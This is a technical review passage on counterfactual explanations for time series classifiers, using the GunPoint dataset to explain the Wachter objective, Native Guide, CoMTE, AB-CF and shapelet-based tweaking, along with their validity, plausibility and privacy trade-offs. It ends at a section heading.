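# Counterfactual explanations for time series classification: the main method families and how they are evaluated

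## What is a counterfactual explanation of a time series classifier?

A time series is a sequence of measurements ordered in time, such as the voltage of a heartbeat or the vibration of a motor. A time series classifier is a program, often a neural network, that assigns such a sequence to one of a fixed set of classes, for instance "normal" or "abnormal" heartbeat. A counterfactual explanation of one of its decisions is a second series, close to the original, that the same classifier puts in a different class. The differences between the two series show a change that would have been enough to alter the decision.

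The idea entered machine learning through a debate about automated decisions on people. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling a refused loan applicant, for example, that their income was £30,000 and that they would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. A network may contain millions of interacting numbers, which are almost impossible to explain to a layperson. The statement about income avoids this problem because it refers only to the input and the decision.

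A time series x with N channels and T time steps is an N × T array of numbers. Each channel is a separate measurement over the same time steps, such as one electrode of a heart recording, and a univariate series has a single channel. The classifier f gives x a probability for each class and predicts the class with the highest one. The query series is the x whose classification somebody wants explained. The counterfactual x′ is a changed version of x that is meant to be classified as a different class, called the target class. With two classes, the target is the one f did not predict for x, but with more, someone has to choose it, and the explanation depends on that choice.

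### GunPoint, a running example

In *The UCR Time Series Archive*, Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018) call the GunPoint dataset the "iris data" of their field, after the flower measurements that statisticians have long used to test their methods, and say that over a thousand papers use it. A woman and a man perform two actions in front of a camera. In the Gun class, the actor draws a replica gun from a hip holster, aims it at a target for about a second, puts it back and lowers the hand. In the Point class, the actor makes the same movement with an index finger. According to the documentation of pyts, a Python library for time series, the creators tracked the horizontal and vertical position of the centre of the right hand. The two coordinates were highly correlated, and the published data contain only the horizontal one. Each recording is therefore a 1 × 150 array, with 50 recordings for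 training and 150 for testing.

Plots of the two classes look much alike, with a rise as the arm goes up, a plateau, and a fall. *Interpretable Time Series Classification using All-Subsequence Learning and Symbolic Representations* (2018) locates the difference at the start and end of the motion. A Gun series has a small perturbation at each point, presumably where the hand fetches and returns the gun. A Point series has a small dip as the motion ends.

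The older way to explain a classifier's decision on such a curve is a saliency map, which weights each time step by how much it contributes to the output. One kind is the class activation map, which can be computed directly from the final layers of certain convolutional networks. *Deep learning for time series classification* (2020) shows these maps for two networks trained on GunPoint. Both networks give almost no weight to the plateau and high weight to the stretch where the actor raises the arm.

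A saliency map shows a reader where to look, but not whether the hand was too far forward or too far back in that stretch, how far it would have to move, or whether moving it would change the class. A counterfactual for a Gun series answers these questions with a concrete curve that the classifier labels Point, for example one in which the early perturbation is gone and a dip appears at the end. However, it shows only one sufficient change, whereas a saliency map assigns a weight to every step. Wachter and colleagues warn that a variable may have mattered to the decision even if the counterfactual leaves it unchanged. A GunPoint counterfactual that edits only the last second is therefore not evidence that the classifier ignores the first.

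Most series in the archive are z-normalised, meaning that each has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Dau and colleagues justify this using GunPoint as an example. Without normalisation, a classifier could rely on the absolute height of the hand, and would then fail if the camera zoomed or an actor wore higher heels. A counterfactual edits the normalised values, so its changes to the hand's height are measured in standard deviations rather than centimetres.

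GunPoint belongs to the UCR archive, a collection of univariate datasets that began with 16 in 2002 and has held 128 since 2018. The UEA archive, its multivariate counterpart, started with 30 datasets in 2018. Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues (2026) have now enlarged it to 133 classification problems in *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning*. Nearly all the methods discussed below were tested on datasets from these two archives, but usually on a small part of them. Kan, Rezaei and Liu (2024), in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Interpretability in Deep Learning Models for Time Series Classification*, observe that counterfactual studies often use five to ten datasets and a single classifier. Dau and colleagues show how much the choice of datasets can make a method look better than it is. They present a new distance measure that beats the Euclidean distance on all of 20 datasets,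 then reveal that it consists of discarding the first quarter of every series. On the 85 datasets then available, it wins on only 19. GunPoint is also an easy dataset, one of twelve on which at least one algorithm has reached 100% accuracy.

### The Wachter objective

To find a counterfactual automatically, one needs a quantity to minimise. Wachter and colleagues proposed this one, and most later methods either use it or define themselves against it:

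λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

In this formula, f(x′) is a single output of the classifier, such as the probability of Point, and y′ is the desired output, here 1. The squared difference is large when the classifier assigns the target class a low probability and shrinks to zero as that probability approaches 1. The second term, d(x, x′), is the distance between the query and the candidate, so it penalises every change to the query. The number λ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

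Suppose the classifier gives a Gun series a 0.1 probability of being Point. Leaving the series unchanged gives a loss of λ × 0.81, since the distance is zero. At λ = 0.1 that loss is 0.081, so any edit with a distance above 0.081 would increase it, and the search stays where it is. At λ = 100 the loss for the unchanged series is 81, so a substantial edit can reduce it. Wachter and colleagues therefore solve for x′, raise λ, and repeat until the output is close enough to the target. They write this formally as a minimum over x′ and a maximum over λ. Because λ can grow without limit, any remaining gap between f(x′) and y′ would make the loss infinite, so the expression is equivalent to finding the nearest x′ for which f(x′) equals y′. They run the search from several random starting points because it can get stuck, and suggest offering the different end points as alternative explanations.

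Which counterfactual is nearest depends on how distance is measured. Three distances are common in the literature. L1, or Manhattan distance, adds up the absolute differences between corresponding values. L2, or Euclidean distance, takes the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The maximum distance keeps only the largest absolute difference. If a counterfactual shifts ten steps by 1 each, L1 gives 10, L2 about 3.2 and the maximum distance 1. If it shifts one step by 10, all three give 10. L2 therefore favors small changes spread over many steps, whereas L1 tends in practice to leave most values unchanged.

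Wachter and colleagues chose L1 and divided each difference by the variable's median absolute deviation, so that a variable that fluctuates a lot in the data can change more for the same increase in distance. In their own test, the choice of distance changed the counterfactual for the same student and network. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, then looked for changes that would bring each prediction to the average. One student had a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39. With plain squared L2, the counterfactual lowered the grade average to 3.0 and set race to 0.3, although race could only be 0 or 1 in the data. With the weighted L1 and race restricted to those two values, it kept the grade average at 3.1 and lowered the exam score to 34.

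Researchers mostly judge counterfactuals by four criteria, whose formulas and weaknesses need a discussion of their own:

- Validity: does the classifier give the counterfactual the target class?
- Proximity: how small is its distance from the query series?
- Sparsity: what share of the values did the method change?
- Plausibility: how well does the result fit the distribution of real series?

The Wachter objective has explicit terms for validity and proximity, and its L1 distance produces some sparsity. It has no term for plausibility, so an optimal counterfactual could set the race variable to 0.3.

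### Why a series is not a row in a table

That omission does more damage with series than with tables. The order of the columns in a table of applicants is arbitrary, but the order of the values in a series is fundamental, as Middlehurst and colleagues stress in their definition, because neighbouring values depend on each other. The L1, L2 and maximum distances all ignore this order, so they stay the same if the time steps of the query and the counterfactual are shuffled in the same way. A counterfactual that moves a single segment is useful to a reader and one that adds high-frequency noise to the whole series is not, but the two can be at the same L2 distance from the query, as Schlegel and Seidl (2026) point out in *What-If Explanations Over Time*, a survey of the field.

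Sparsity also needs rethinking for time series. For tabular data, psychological research suggests that a good counterfactual should change no more than two features. Applied to GunPoint, that rule would produce a smooth hand movement with two isolated spikes. Delaney, Greene and Keane (2020), in *Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification*, call the rule untenable for time series. They argue that meaningful information is found in contiguous stretches, so a good counterfactual should alter only one such stretch. This is persuasive for GunPoint, where the events that distinguish the classes are brief, but less so when a class depends on a slow trend across the whole recording. Schlegel and Seidl note that methods restricted to segments may find no valid counterfactual in such cases.

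Another difficulty is that L2 is sensitive to timing. If an actor starts the same movement five frames later, the curve has the same shape, but the distance is large because L2 compares values at the same time step. Dynamic time warping (DTW) was designed to handle such shifts. It matches each point in one series to one or more nearby points in the other, keeps the order of time, and adds up the differences along the alignment that makes their total smallest. A window limits how far apart in time two matched points may be. With a window of zero, DTW is just the Euclidean distance, and Dau and colleagues find that a window wider than 20% of the series length is seldom needed. This tolerance is a drawback for explanation when the timing itself separates the classes, because DTW will then assign a small distance to a decisive change.

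When a time series has several channels, their measurements tend to move together. If GunPoint had kept the vertical coordinate, a counterfactual that changed only the horizontal one could easily trace a path that no arm makes. Schlegel and Seidl report that most current methods do not guarantee that the channels stay coordinated and rely on the classifier to penalise odd combinations, which it is not necessarily trained to do.

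An autoencoder can account for all these dependencies at once. It consists of two neural networks. The first compresses a series into a short list of numbers, and the second rebuilds the series from that list. After training on real series, an autoencoder typically rebuilds similar ones well and unfamiliar ones badly, so some researchers use the rebuilding error as a rough measure of plausibility. Others search for counterfactuals among the compressed lists, which make up the latent space, and use the second network to turn the result back into a series.

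### Adversarial examples and causal claims

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Wachter and colleagues describe the result of DeepFool, a method that looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its class, as "a counterfactual by a different name". With a suitable distance measure, searching for an adversarial example is the same as searching for a counterfactual.

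Adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations differ in what makes the result good. An attacker wants a change that nobody notices, even if the altered input could never occur. In an explanation, the reader must be able to see the change, and the changed series must be one that could occur. Wachter and colleagues considered it at least as important for a counterfactual to come from a possible world as from a nearby one. They doubted that methods like theirs could be relied on for images until someone found a way to characterise what real images look like. Time series have the same problem. Kan and colleagues show a GunPoint counterfactual, made with the Wachter objective, in which only two altered steps are visible although all 150 values have changed. If the invisible changes help flip the class, the picture misleads anyone who reads it as an explanation.

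A counterfactual explanation describes only what the classifier would output for a different input. It does not show that the same change would affect the outcome in the real world. Wachter and colleagues compare this to a person's beliefs. If someone trusts a coworker for being a Capricorn, they would have trusted that coworker less with a different birthday, but this is not evidence for astrology.

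With medical data, it is easy to confuse a change in the classifier's label with a change in the patient's condition. Delaney and colleagues imagine a cardiologist who sees a patient's normal heartbeat next to a counterfactual one, and they take the pair to mean that if the patient's trace changes in this way, the patient is having a heart attack. The pair shows only that the network would label the second trace a heart attack. This difference matters more when the explanation is also used as advice. Schlegel and Seidl hold that a recommendation should include only changes that correspond to real interventions, since altering an effect without its cause is impossible, and they find that few methods check for this. Wachter and colleagues left causal models out on purpose, arguing that accurate ones are hard to build and that a person who only wants to check a decision for wrong data does not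 need one. Both positions are reasonable for their intended uses, but nearly all the methods for time series leave out causal models, including those whose papers discuss guiding treatment.

### How authors sort the methods

There is no agreed classification of the methods. Schlegel and Seidl use six categories: optimisation-based, evolutionary, instance-based, latent space, segment-based and hybrid. Kan and colleagues use two, heuristic methods that follow fixed rules and optimisation-based methods that minimise a loss. Both schemes have an optimisation-based category, but they don't put the same methods in it. Schlegel and Seidl include CoMTE, which explains decisions about multivariate series by copying whole channels from a real series, while Kan and colleagues class it as heuristic. Both labels are defensible, since CoMTE uses a loss function to choose which channels to copy.

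Counterfactual methods fall into five families according to where the change to the time series comes from. Grouping them this way helps a reader decide whether to believe a counterfactual, because its typical faults come from the same source.

| Where the change comes from | Example | Schlegel and Seidl | Kan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real series of another class | Native Guide, CoMTE | Instance-based; optimisation-based | Heuristic |
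| Extracted features, such as shapelets (short subsequences that help to tell classes apart) | SETS | Segment-based | Heuristic |
| Gradients, which indicate how each value should move to lower an objective | The Wachter objective | Optimisation-based | Optimisation-based |
| Evolutionary search, which mutates and recombines candidates | TSEvo | Evolutionary | Optimisation-based |
| A trained generator, such as an autoencoder | LASTS | Latent space | Optimisation-based |

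These categories also overlap. TSEvo, for example, can recombine segments of real data during its evolutionary search, and several methods use a saliency map to select where to edit before choosing the new values.

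## How can a counterfactual be assembled from real series?

A classifier's training set already contains series of every class, so the simplest way to get a counterfactual is to look one up. For a GunPoint recording that the classifier labels Gun, a program can return the closest Point recording in the training set, called the nearest unlike neighbour. The search takes almost no time with only 50 training recordings, and the result is plausible because it is a recording of a real movement.

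As an explanation it is poor. The neighbour differs from the query almost everywhere, including in ways that have nothing to do with the class. GunPoint has two actors, so the nearest Point recording may show the other person. A reader then cannot separate the effect of the missing gun from the effect of a different arm. The neighbour is more useful as a baseline, since a more elaborate method ought to get closer to the query than a lookup does. Delaney and colleagues measure this with a ratio:

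relative distance = d(query, counterfactual) / d(query, neighbour)

A ratio of 0.5 means the counterfactual is half as far from the query as the neighbour is. If the ratio is above 1, the method did worse on that distance than simply retrieving the neighbour.

### Native Guide

Delaney and colleagues designed Native Guide to keep much of the neighbour's realism while changing less of the query. The main version takes its saliency weights from a class activation map and works as follows:

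1. Retrieve the nearest unlike neighbour.
2. Find the short window of the series with the highest total saliency.
3. Overwrite that window of the query with the neighbour's values at the same time steps.
4. Run the classifier on the result. If the class has not changed, lengthen the window and go back to step 2.

For example, suppose a classifier scores a series of six values by adding the fourth value, three times the fifth and twice the sixth. It predicts the class Point when the score is below 6. The saliency weights are then 0, 0, 0, 1, 3 and 2.

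| Series | Values | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 0, 1, 5, 5, 2, 1 | 13 | Gun |
| Neighbour | 0, 2, 5, 4, 0, −1 | 2 | Point |
| Query with step 5 copied | 0, 1, 5, 5, 0, 1 | 7 | Gun |
| Query with steps 5 and 6 copied | 0, 1, 5, 5, 0, −1 | 3 | Point |

The most salient step is the fifth. Copying the neighbour's value there lowers the score to 7, so the class is still Gun. The most salient window of two steps covers the fifth and sixth, and copying both values flips the class, so the method stops. It has changed two values, whereas the neighbour differs from the query in four. The counterfactual's L1 distance from the query is 4 and the neighbour's is 6, which gives a relative distance of 0.67.

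With this kind of copying, the relative distance cannot exceed 1 for L1, L2 or the maximum distance, because each copied value is as far from the query's value as the neighbour's is at that step, and the other values don't change.

Native Guide may not find the smallest change that flips the class, because it tries only the most salient window of each length and a shorter one elsewhere might also work. Kan and colleagues plot a GunPoint case in which it replaced the entire peak of the curve. The new curve was smooth, but a replacement that large does not show which part of the movement mattered. A user who wants a different counterfactual for the same query can start again from the second-nearest unlike neighbour.

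Kan and colleagues had to leave Native Guide out of their tests on a multilayer perceptron, a plain network without convolutions, because class activation maps do not exist for such a network. One alternative that Delaney and colleagues offer is to take the weights from SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributes to a prediction and can do so from the classifier's outputs alone. The rest of the procedure stays the same. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) also recommends SHAP when the model's internals are not accessible.

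The other way is to align the whole query and neighbour with DTW and compute their weighted average, called a weighted barycentre. More weight on the neighbour makes the target class more likely but moves the counterfactual further from the query. This method produces no abrupt joins, but it can alter every time step.

The two versions often go by the same name. *M-CELS* (2024), which introduces a saliency-based method for multivariate series, describes its Native Guide baseline as the averaging version. A poor sparsity score for "NG-CF" in such a comparison does not mean that window copying would also score badly.

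### When is the result certain to be valid?

If no shorter window flips the class, Native Guide's window grows to cover the whole series, and the counterfactual is then the neighbour itself. Kan and colleagues conclude that the method is guaranteed to produce valid counterfactuals.

The guarantee holds only if the classifier itself assigns the neighbour to the target class. Suppose the training set contains a Point recording that the network misclassifies as Gun. A program that picks neighbours by their true label may retrieve this recording, copy longer and longer windows from it, and end up with the complete series, which the network still classifies as Gun. Delaney and colleagues avoid this by defining the guide as an existing counterfactual, but descriptions of the method often say only "a different label", which could mean the true label or the predicted one. The distinction has no effect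 when a network classifies all its training data correctly, and it matters more as training accuracy falls.

In practice the guarantee does not always hold. Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent*, ran four methods on 100 test series from each of four datasets. On ECG200, a heartbeat dataset, they counted 28 invalid results for Native Guide, 10 for CoMTE and 40 for a third neighbour-based method, AB-CF. On another heartbeat dataset, all three had none. The counts seem to include queries for which a method returned nothing, and the paper does not trace the causes. CoMTE has the same count as TSEvo on all four datasets, although TSEvo is an evolutionary method that works quite differently, so something in the shared set-up may have caused those failures.

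An implementation can also break the guarantee. Kan and colleagues found that the code they used for Native Guide stopped lengthening the window at 500 steps, so it couldn't find counterfactuals for some longer series. The published algorithm has no such limit, and they removed it from the code.

A valid counterfactual may lose its target class when noise is added. Chukwu and colleagues added random noise to the valid ECG200 counterfactuals. With noise at 0.4 times the standard deviation of the series, fewer than 40% of Native Guide's counterfactuals kept the target class, whereas the classifier still labelled more than 65% of the original heartbeats correctly with noise three times as strong. This is probably because Native Guide stops at the first window that flips the class, which leaves the series just across the decision boundary. CoMTE's results deteriorated more slowly. Because ECG200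 has only one channel, CoMTE had to replace the whole series with a real heartbeat of the other class, which usually lies further from the boundary.

### The first tests of Native Guide

In 2021, Delaney and colleagues tested the window-copying version on five UCR datasets: GunPoint, ECG200, simulated curves, traffic counts and coffee bean spectra. They used a fully convolutional network as the classifier and compared this version with the unaltered neighbour and the Wachter objective.

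Both Native Guide and the Wachter objective produced counterfactuals significantly closer to the query than the neighbour on L1 and L2. Native Guide's copying rule ensures that its counterfactuals are closer, so only the size of the gain is informative. On the maximum distance, the Wachter counterfactuals were consistently further from the query than the neighbour, which Delaney and colleagues attributed to erratic spikes. They had minimised the objective with Nelder–Mead, a gradient-free search, so the result may be partly due to the optimiser as well as the objective.

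The second experiment used four outlier detectors to test whether the counterfactuals looked like real data. An isolation forest flags series that a few random splits can separate from the rest. The local outlier factor flags series in sparser regions than their neighbours. The other two detectors are one-class support vector machines (SVMs), which draw a boundary around the training data. One uses the raw values, and the other uses the matrix profile, which records how far each window of a series is from its best match. The table shows the percentage of counterfactuals that each detector flagged, with the Wachter objective first and Native Guide second.

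| Dataset | Isolation forest | Local outlier factor | SVM, raw values | SVM, matrix profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBF (simulated) | 15 / 9 | 9 / 0 | 69 / 50 | 61 / 34 |
| Chinatown (traffic) | 48 / 37 | 11 / 0 | 44 / 7 | 87 / 22 |
| Coffee | 41 / 37 | 4 / 4 | 25 / 14 | 43 / 21 |
| ECG200 | 28 / 26 | 22 / 2 | 50 / 16 | 44 / 13 |
| GunPoint | 23 / 20 | 19 / 23 | 18 / 11 | 57 / 30 |

Native Guide has a lower rate of flagged counterfactuals than this version of the Wachter objective in 18 of the 20 comparisons, with one tie on Coffee and one loss on GunPoint. This is good evidence that it produces fewer odd counterfactuals. How many it produces is much less clear, because the detectors disagree widely. On the simulated curves, one detector flags none of Native Guide's counterfactuals and another flags half. Some flags may also be false alarms, since the comparison gives no rates for unaltered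 real series.

The most convincing example comes from the coffee data. To change the predicted class from one kind of bean to the other, Native Guide copied a window from the part of the spectrum that reflects caffeine content, which is lower in Arabica beans than in Robusta.

### CoMTE: swapping whole channels

Native Guide's window copying was designed for series with one channel. A supercomputer's monitoring system records hundreds of channels for each node (one of the machine's computers), such as memory use and network traffic. An engineer who wants to know why a classifier diagnosed a fault cannot compare two such recordings by eye. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data* (Ates, Aksar and colleagues, 2020) therefore introduces CoMTE, a method that replaces whole channels. CoMTE takes one training series of the target class, called the distractor,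 and replaces as few of the query's channels as possible with the distractor's.

If x is the query and x_dist the distractor, the counterfactual is

x′ = (I − A) · x + A · x_dist

Here I is the identity matrix and A is a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones. A one in position j means that channel j comes from the distractor. To choose A, the method minimises this loss:

max(0, 0.95 − p)² + λ · max(0, s − 3)

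Here p is the classifier's probability of the target class for x′, and s is the number of swapped channels. The first term is zero once p reaches 0.95. Ates and colleagues found that pushing p to 1 was usually infeasible and hardly changed the explanation. The second term is zero for up to three swaps, a limit they took from research on how many causes people want in an explanation. Two swaps with a probability of 0.90 give a loss of 0.0025, while five swaps with a probability of 0.97 give 2λ. Because the second term is the same for one swap as for three, the loss alone does not favour the shortest explanation.

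Ates and colleagues prove that finding the best set of channels is NP-hard, which means that a method that solved every case quickly would also solve many well-known problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. Their proof starts from one of these, the hitting set problem, which is to find the smallest group of elements that includes at least one member of each of several sets. They turn every element into a channel with a single time step and every set into a decision tree. The query consists of zeros and the distractor of ones. Each tree votes for the target class if any channel in its set is one. All the trees vote for the target class exactly when the swapped channels include at least one member of every set, so the smallest successful swap is also the smallest hitting set.

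The proof concerns the worst case, but ordinary cases are large enough to rule out trying everything. One of the telemetry datasets has 839 channels, which gives about 98 million possible groups of three. CoMTE uses two shortcuts:

- The greedy search tries each channel in turn, keeps the swap that raises the target probability most, and repeats this until the probability reaches 0.95.
- Random-restart hill climbing is faster. It begins with a random set of channels, tries small random changes to the set, and keeps any change that does not increase the loss. It does this from several starting points.

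After hill climbing, the method removes swaps that don't affect the target probability. If no swaps remain, it uses the greedy search instead.

CoMTE repeats the search for several distractors and keeps the solution with the lowest loss. The distractors are the query's nearest neighbours, by Euclidean distance, among the training series that the classifier correctly assigns to the target class. This filter guarantees that a valid counterfactual exists, because swapping every channel turns the query into the distractor. Ates and colleagues use a single distractor per explanation because a mixture of channels from several series might never reach the target class. The greedy search also requires the distractor to have a target-class probability of at least 0.95. A distractor at 0.6 would still give a valid counterfactual, but the search could run out of channels before meeting its stopping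 rule.

### What CoMTE found in computer telemetry

Ates and colleagues tried the method on three telemetry datasets from supercomputers and one dataset of hand signals. For the first dataset, they ran scientific programs with and without artificial faults. One fault was a memory leak, in which a program keeps claiming memory without releasing it. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to recognise the faults from statistics such as the mean and maximum of each channel.

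To change one diagnosis from "memory leak" to "healthy", CoMTE replaced two channels. One was the number of memory pages allocated per second, which rose and fell periodically in the leaking run. The other counted successful allocations of unusually large pages. A leak need not affect that count, so the researchers suspected from its presence in the explanation that their training data came only from machines with little memory fragmentation. SHAP's explanation of the same diagnosis listed 187 features of similar importance. Most of CoMTE's explanations contained fewer than three channels, although difficult cases needed up to ten.

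The researchers also trained simple classifiers that used between five and nine known channels, and checked whether the explanations included only those channels. CoMTE and SHAP never included an unused one. This is a useful check on the code but an easy test for the greedy search, because swapping an unused channel cannot raise the probability. In a harder test, they applied the swaps from one misclassified run to other runs with the same error, and this corrected more than 40% of them on average. An engineer could therefore learn something about a group of errors from one explanation, though usually not about every error in it.

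CoMTE replaces whole channels. If a fault shows up in two seconds of a 45-second recording, CoMTE still replaces all 45 seconds of the affected channel, and the engineer has to find the relevant moment.

### AB-CF: choosing segments by entropy

In *Attention-Based Counterfactual Explanation for Multivariate Time Series*, Li, Bahri and colleagues (2023) instead swap segments of time across all channels. Their method, AB-CF, cuts the query into windows that each cover 10% of its length. It pads each window with zeros to the full length, runs the classifier on it and computes the Shannon entropy of the class probabilities, −Σ p log₂ p. With two classes, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give an entropy of 1, and 0.95 and 0.05 give about 0.29. Low entropy means the classifier is confident about the class from that window alone. AB-CF replaces the lowest-entropy window with the matching part of the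 nearest unlike neighbour, then also replaces the next-lowest, and so on until the class flips. Schlegel and Seidl describe the method as using neural-network attention mechanisms, but the published procedure needs only the classifier's output probabilities.

Entropy is a questionable way to choose which window to replace. A short stretch of signal surrounded by zeros resembles nothing in the training data, and a network's confidence about such inputs can be unfounded. Entropy also ignores which class the classifier favours. A window that it confidently assigns to the target class scores as well as one that it confidently assigns to another class, although replacing the first may not help.

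On seven UEA datasets, AB-CF reached a higher target probability than both the averaging version of Native Guide and an implementation of the Wachter objective, and took less than a second per series. It changed just over half of the values, fewer than either of the other methods. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) reports the same pattern on six datasets, where AB-CF and CoMTE achieve high validity and confidence but change the input extensively.

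### Real parts, unreal wholes

A counterfactual that splices a donor series into the query is not itself a recorded series. Delaney and colleagues argue that a native guide guarantees plausibility because it belongs to the data distribution, and Ates and colleagues hold that real channels make an explanation feasible and realistic. These arguments apply to the donor series and don't guarantee that the spliced result is plausible or realistic.

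The most visible problem occurs at the joins between copied and original values. In the six-step example, the counterfactual falls by 5 between the fourth and fifth steps, from 5 to 0, while the steepest fall is 3 in the query and 4 in the neighbour. Copying one window creates at most two joins, while AB-CF can create two for every separate stretch it replaces. Neither method smooths them. The joins will do little harm where the two series have similar values, which choosing a near neighbour makes more likely but does not guarantee.

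Splicing also disturbs z-normalisation, because a series spliced from two normalised ones is usually not normalised. If all the training series are normalised, the counterfactual then differs from all of them in a way that is hard to see in a plot. Normalising it again would also change the values outside the window, so the change would no longer be local.

CoMTE replaces complete channels, so it never joins two series partway through, but the combined channels may be inconsistent with one another. In the memory-leak explanation, it replaced two of 839 channels. Ates and colleagues mention free memory as another channel that such systems record, and the explanation did not replace it. The random forest classified the counterfactual as healthy, even though it presumably describes a node that allocates memory like a healthy one while its free memory keeps falling.

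A classifier that has learned how channels move together can prevent some of these combinations. In another of the telemetry tests, an autoencoder trained only on healthy runs missed a network fault, and CoMTE had to swap six network channels before the diagnosis changed. Changing the packet count had no effect unless the count of the smaller units that make up packets changed too. This protection depended on what that model had learned, and the engineers who most need an explanation may be those whose model has not learned such relations.

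Chukwu and colleagues criticise AB-CF for results that are valid locally but implausible globally, and say much the same of CoMTE. This criticism matters more for some uses than for others. An engineer who only wants to know which channels a classifier relies on can learn this from an impossible combination, but a doctor who reads the spliced heartbeat as a picture of a possible patient would be misled. One response is to start from a neighbour and then optimise several aims, as CONFETTI does in *Counterfactual Explainable AI (XAI) Method for Deep Learning-Based Multivariate Time Series Classification* (2025).

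### The need for training data

All these methods need access to training series when they produce an explanation, and the result depends on which series are available. The Chinatown dataset has only 20 training series, so the nearest one of the other class may be far from the query. Schlegel and Seidl point out that relying on neighbours also favours common patterns and can overlook rare but valid alternatives. For example, copying from a single neighbour is unlikely to produce an unusual form of a heart condition that no training patient had. Schlegel and Seidl list one method, CFWoT, that edits segments without training data.

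Using real series in explanations can also compromise privacy. When the explanation is the nearest unlike neighbour, a patient who asks about their own heartbeat receives a complete recording of someone else's. Native Guide usually reveals only a window, but in the worst case it returns the full recording. CoMTE reveals complete channels. Ates and colleagues count it as an advantage that administrators can look up the logs of the run that supplied the channels, but being able to trace a recording to a patient would be a serious privacy problem. Asking for several alternative counterfactuals, or submitting many slightly different queries, would expose more of the training set. Neither the Native Guide nor the CoMTE experiments measure this risk. A hospital could limit the search to recordings from patients who have agreed to share them, but a smaller pool would tend to contain more distant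 neighbours.

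## How can features extracted from a series guide the change?

A window copied from a real series shows where a change flips the class, but not which property of the window was responsible. It could be the height of the curve, its shape or the speed of its rise. Feature-based methods try to name that property. They convert the query into a list of features, which are measurable properties of a series, and use the list to decide what to change. The features come in several kinds:

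- A shapelet is a short subsequence that helps to tell classes apart.
- A motif is a subsequence that recurs in the data.
- A discord is a subsequence that has no close match in some reference data, such as the series of another class.
- A symbolic pattern is a coarse description of a subsequence, such as "low, high, medium".
- A frequency component is a wave with a fixed period.
- A summary statistic, such as the mean or the maximum, reduces the whole series to one number.

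### From features back to a series

The classifier takes a series as input, so a method that changes a feature must then find a series with the changed feature. There may be many such series, or none.

Suppose the series 2, 4, 6, whose mean is 4, changes class when its mean reaches 5. The series 3, 5, 7, the series 2, 4, 9 and the series 5, 5, 5 all have a mean of 5. Choosing the one closest to the original can narrow the options, though not always to one. Of these three, 3, 5, 7 is the closest by L2 distance, but it ties with 2, 4, 9 by L1 distance. If the target also includes a maximum of 4, no series can meet it, because a mean cannot exceed the maximum.

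Pattern counts can also conflict. Suppose every value is either low (L) or high (H), and the features are the counts of each two-step pattern. The series L, H, L, H contains LH twice and HL once. If a method changes the HL count to zero but keeps the LH count at two, no series can match those counts, because a series must fall between two rises.

Most of the methods below edit the raw values where a feature occurs and run the classifier on the edited series, so they avoid solving this inversion problem directly.

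### Finding the shapelets

A series seldom contains an exact copy of a shapelet, so a program slides the shapelet along the series and records the smallest distance to any window of the same length. The shapelet counts as present if that distance is below a threshold.

*A Dual-Technique Approach* (Chen, 2023) explains how the shapelet transform, the standard algorithm, ranks its candidates. The algorithm measures each candidate's distance to every training series, sorts the distances and looks for the threshold that best separates the classes. The candidate's score is the information gain, the drop in entropy from the split. With four Gun and four Point series, the entropy before the split is 1. A threshold that separates the classes perfectly reduces it to 0, a gain of 1. If three Gun series fall below the threshold and the other five series above it, the remaining entropy is about 0.45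 and the gain is 0.55.

The search is slow because every subsequence is a candidate. The 50 training series of GunPoint contain about 551,000 subsequences of three or more steps, and the algorithm has to compare each one with all 50 series. Chen uses a faster variant that samples candidates at random and stops at a time limit, so it can miss the best one.

### Tweaking a shapelet forest

One of the earliest methods has a precise answer to the inversion problem. Karlsson, Rebane and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable time series tweaking via irreversible and reversible temporal transformations*, explain the decisions of a random shapelet forest. This classifier consists of many decision trees that vote. Each branching point in a tree checks whether the distance between the series and one shapelet is at most a threshold. To move a series into the target class, the algorithm takes a path through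 a tree that ends in that class and makes the series meet every condition along it:

- If the path requires a shapelet that is missing, the algorithm takes the best-matching window and moves its values in a straight line towards the shapelet until the distance is just under the threshold.
- If the path forbids a shapelet that is present, the algorithm pushes the matching window away until the distance exceeds the threshold, and repeats this for any other matches.

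For example, suppose the shapelet is (0, 2, 0), the best-matching window is (0, 5, 4) and the distance threshold is 2. The window is at distance 5 from the shapelet. Moving it three fifths of the way towards the shapelet gives (0, 3.2, 1.6), which is at distance exactly 2. This is the smallest Euclidean change to that window that meets the condition.

Where windows overlap, meeting one condition can break another. The reversible version of the algorithm lets later changes overwrite earlier ones. The irreversible version locks each segment once it has changed, which keeps the edits more compact but may leave some conditions unmet. In both versions, each candidate comes from a single path in a single tree, so the algorithm runs it through the whole forest and keeps the closest candidate that flips the majority vote. Karlsson and colleagues also proved that finding the fewest changes is NP-hard,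 using a variant of the hitting set problem in which hitting half of the sets is enough, because a forest decides by majority. Ates and colleagues later used the hitting set problem for CoMTE.

On 26 two-class UCR datasets, the reversible version's counterfactuals had a mean Euclidean distance of 2.31 from the query, against 2.53 for the irreversible version and 8.96 for the nearest training series of the target class. The reversible version changed 57% of the values and the irreversible version 49%, which is a lot for edits to segments. On GunPoint, the reversible version's distance was 1.98, about half of the neighbour's 3.70. In one GunPoint example, changes to two short segments turned a Point recording into a Gun. On the Wine dataset, however, the counterfactual was three times as far from the query as the neighbour, so using the neighbour itself would have been better.

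This exact inversion is possible because the forest contains explicit thresholds, which a neural network lacks. Extremum's *Glacier*, a web tool, still offers shapelet counterfactuals for tree-based classifiers under the name Wildboar and lets users set the number of shapelets and the depth of the trees.

### Inserting shapelets for any classifier

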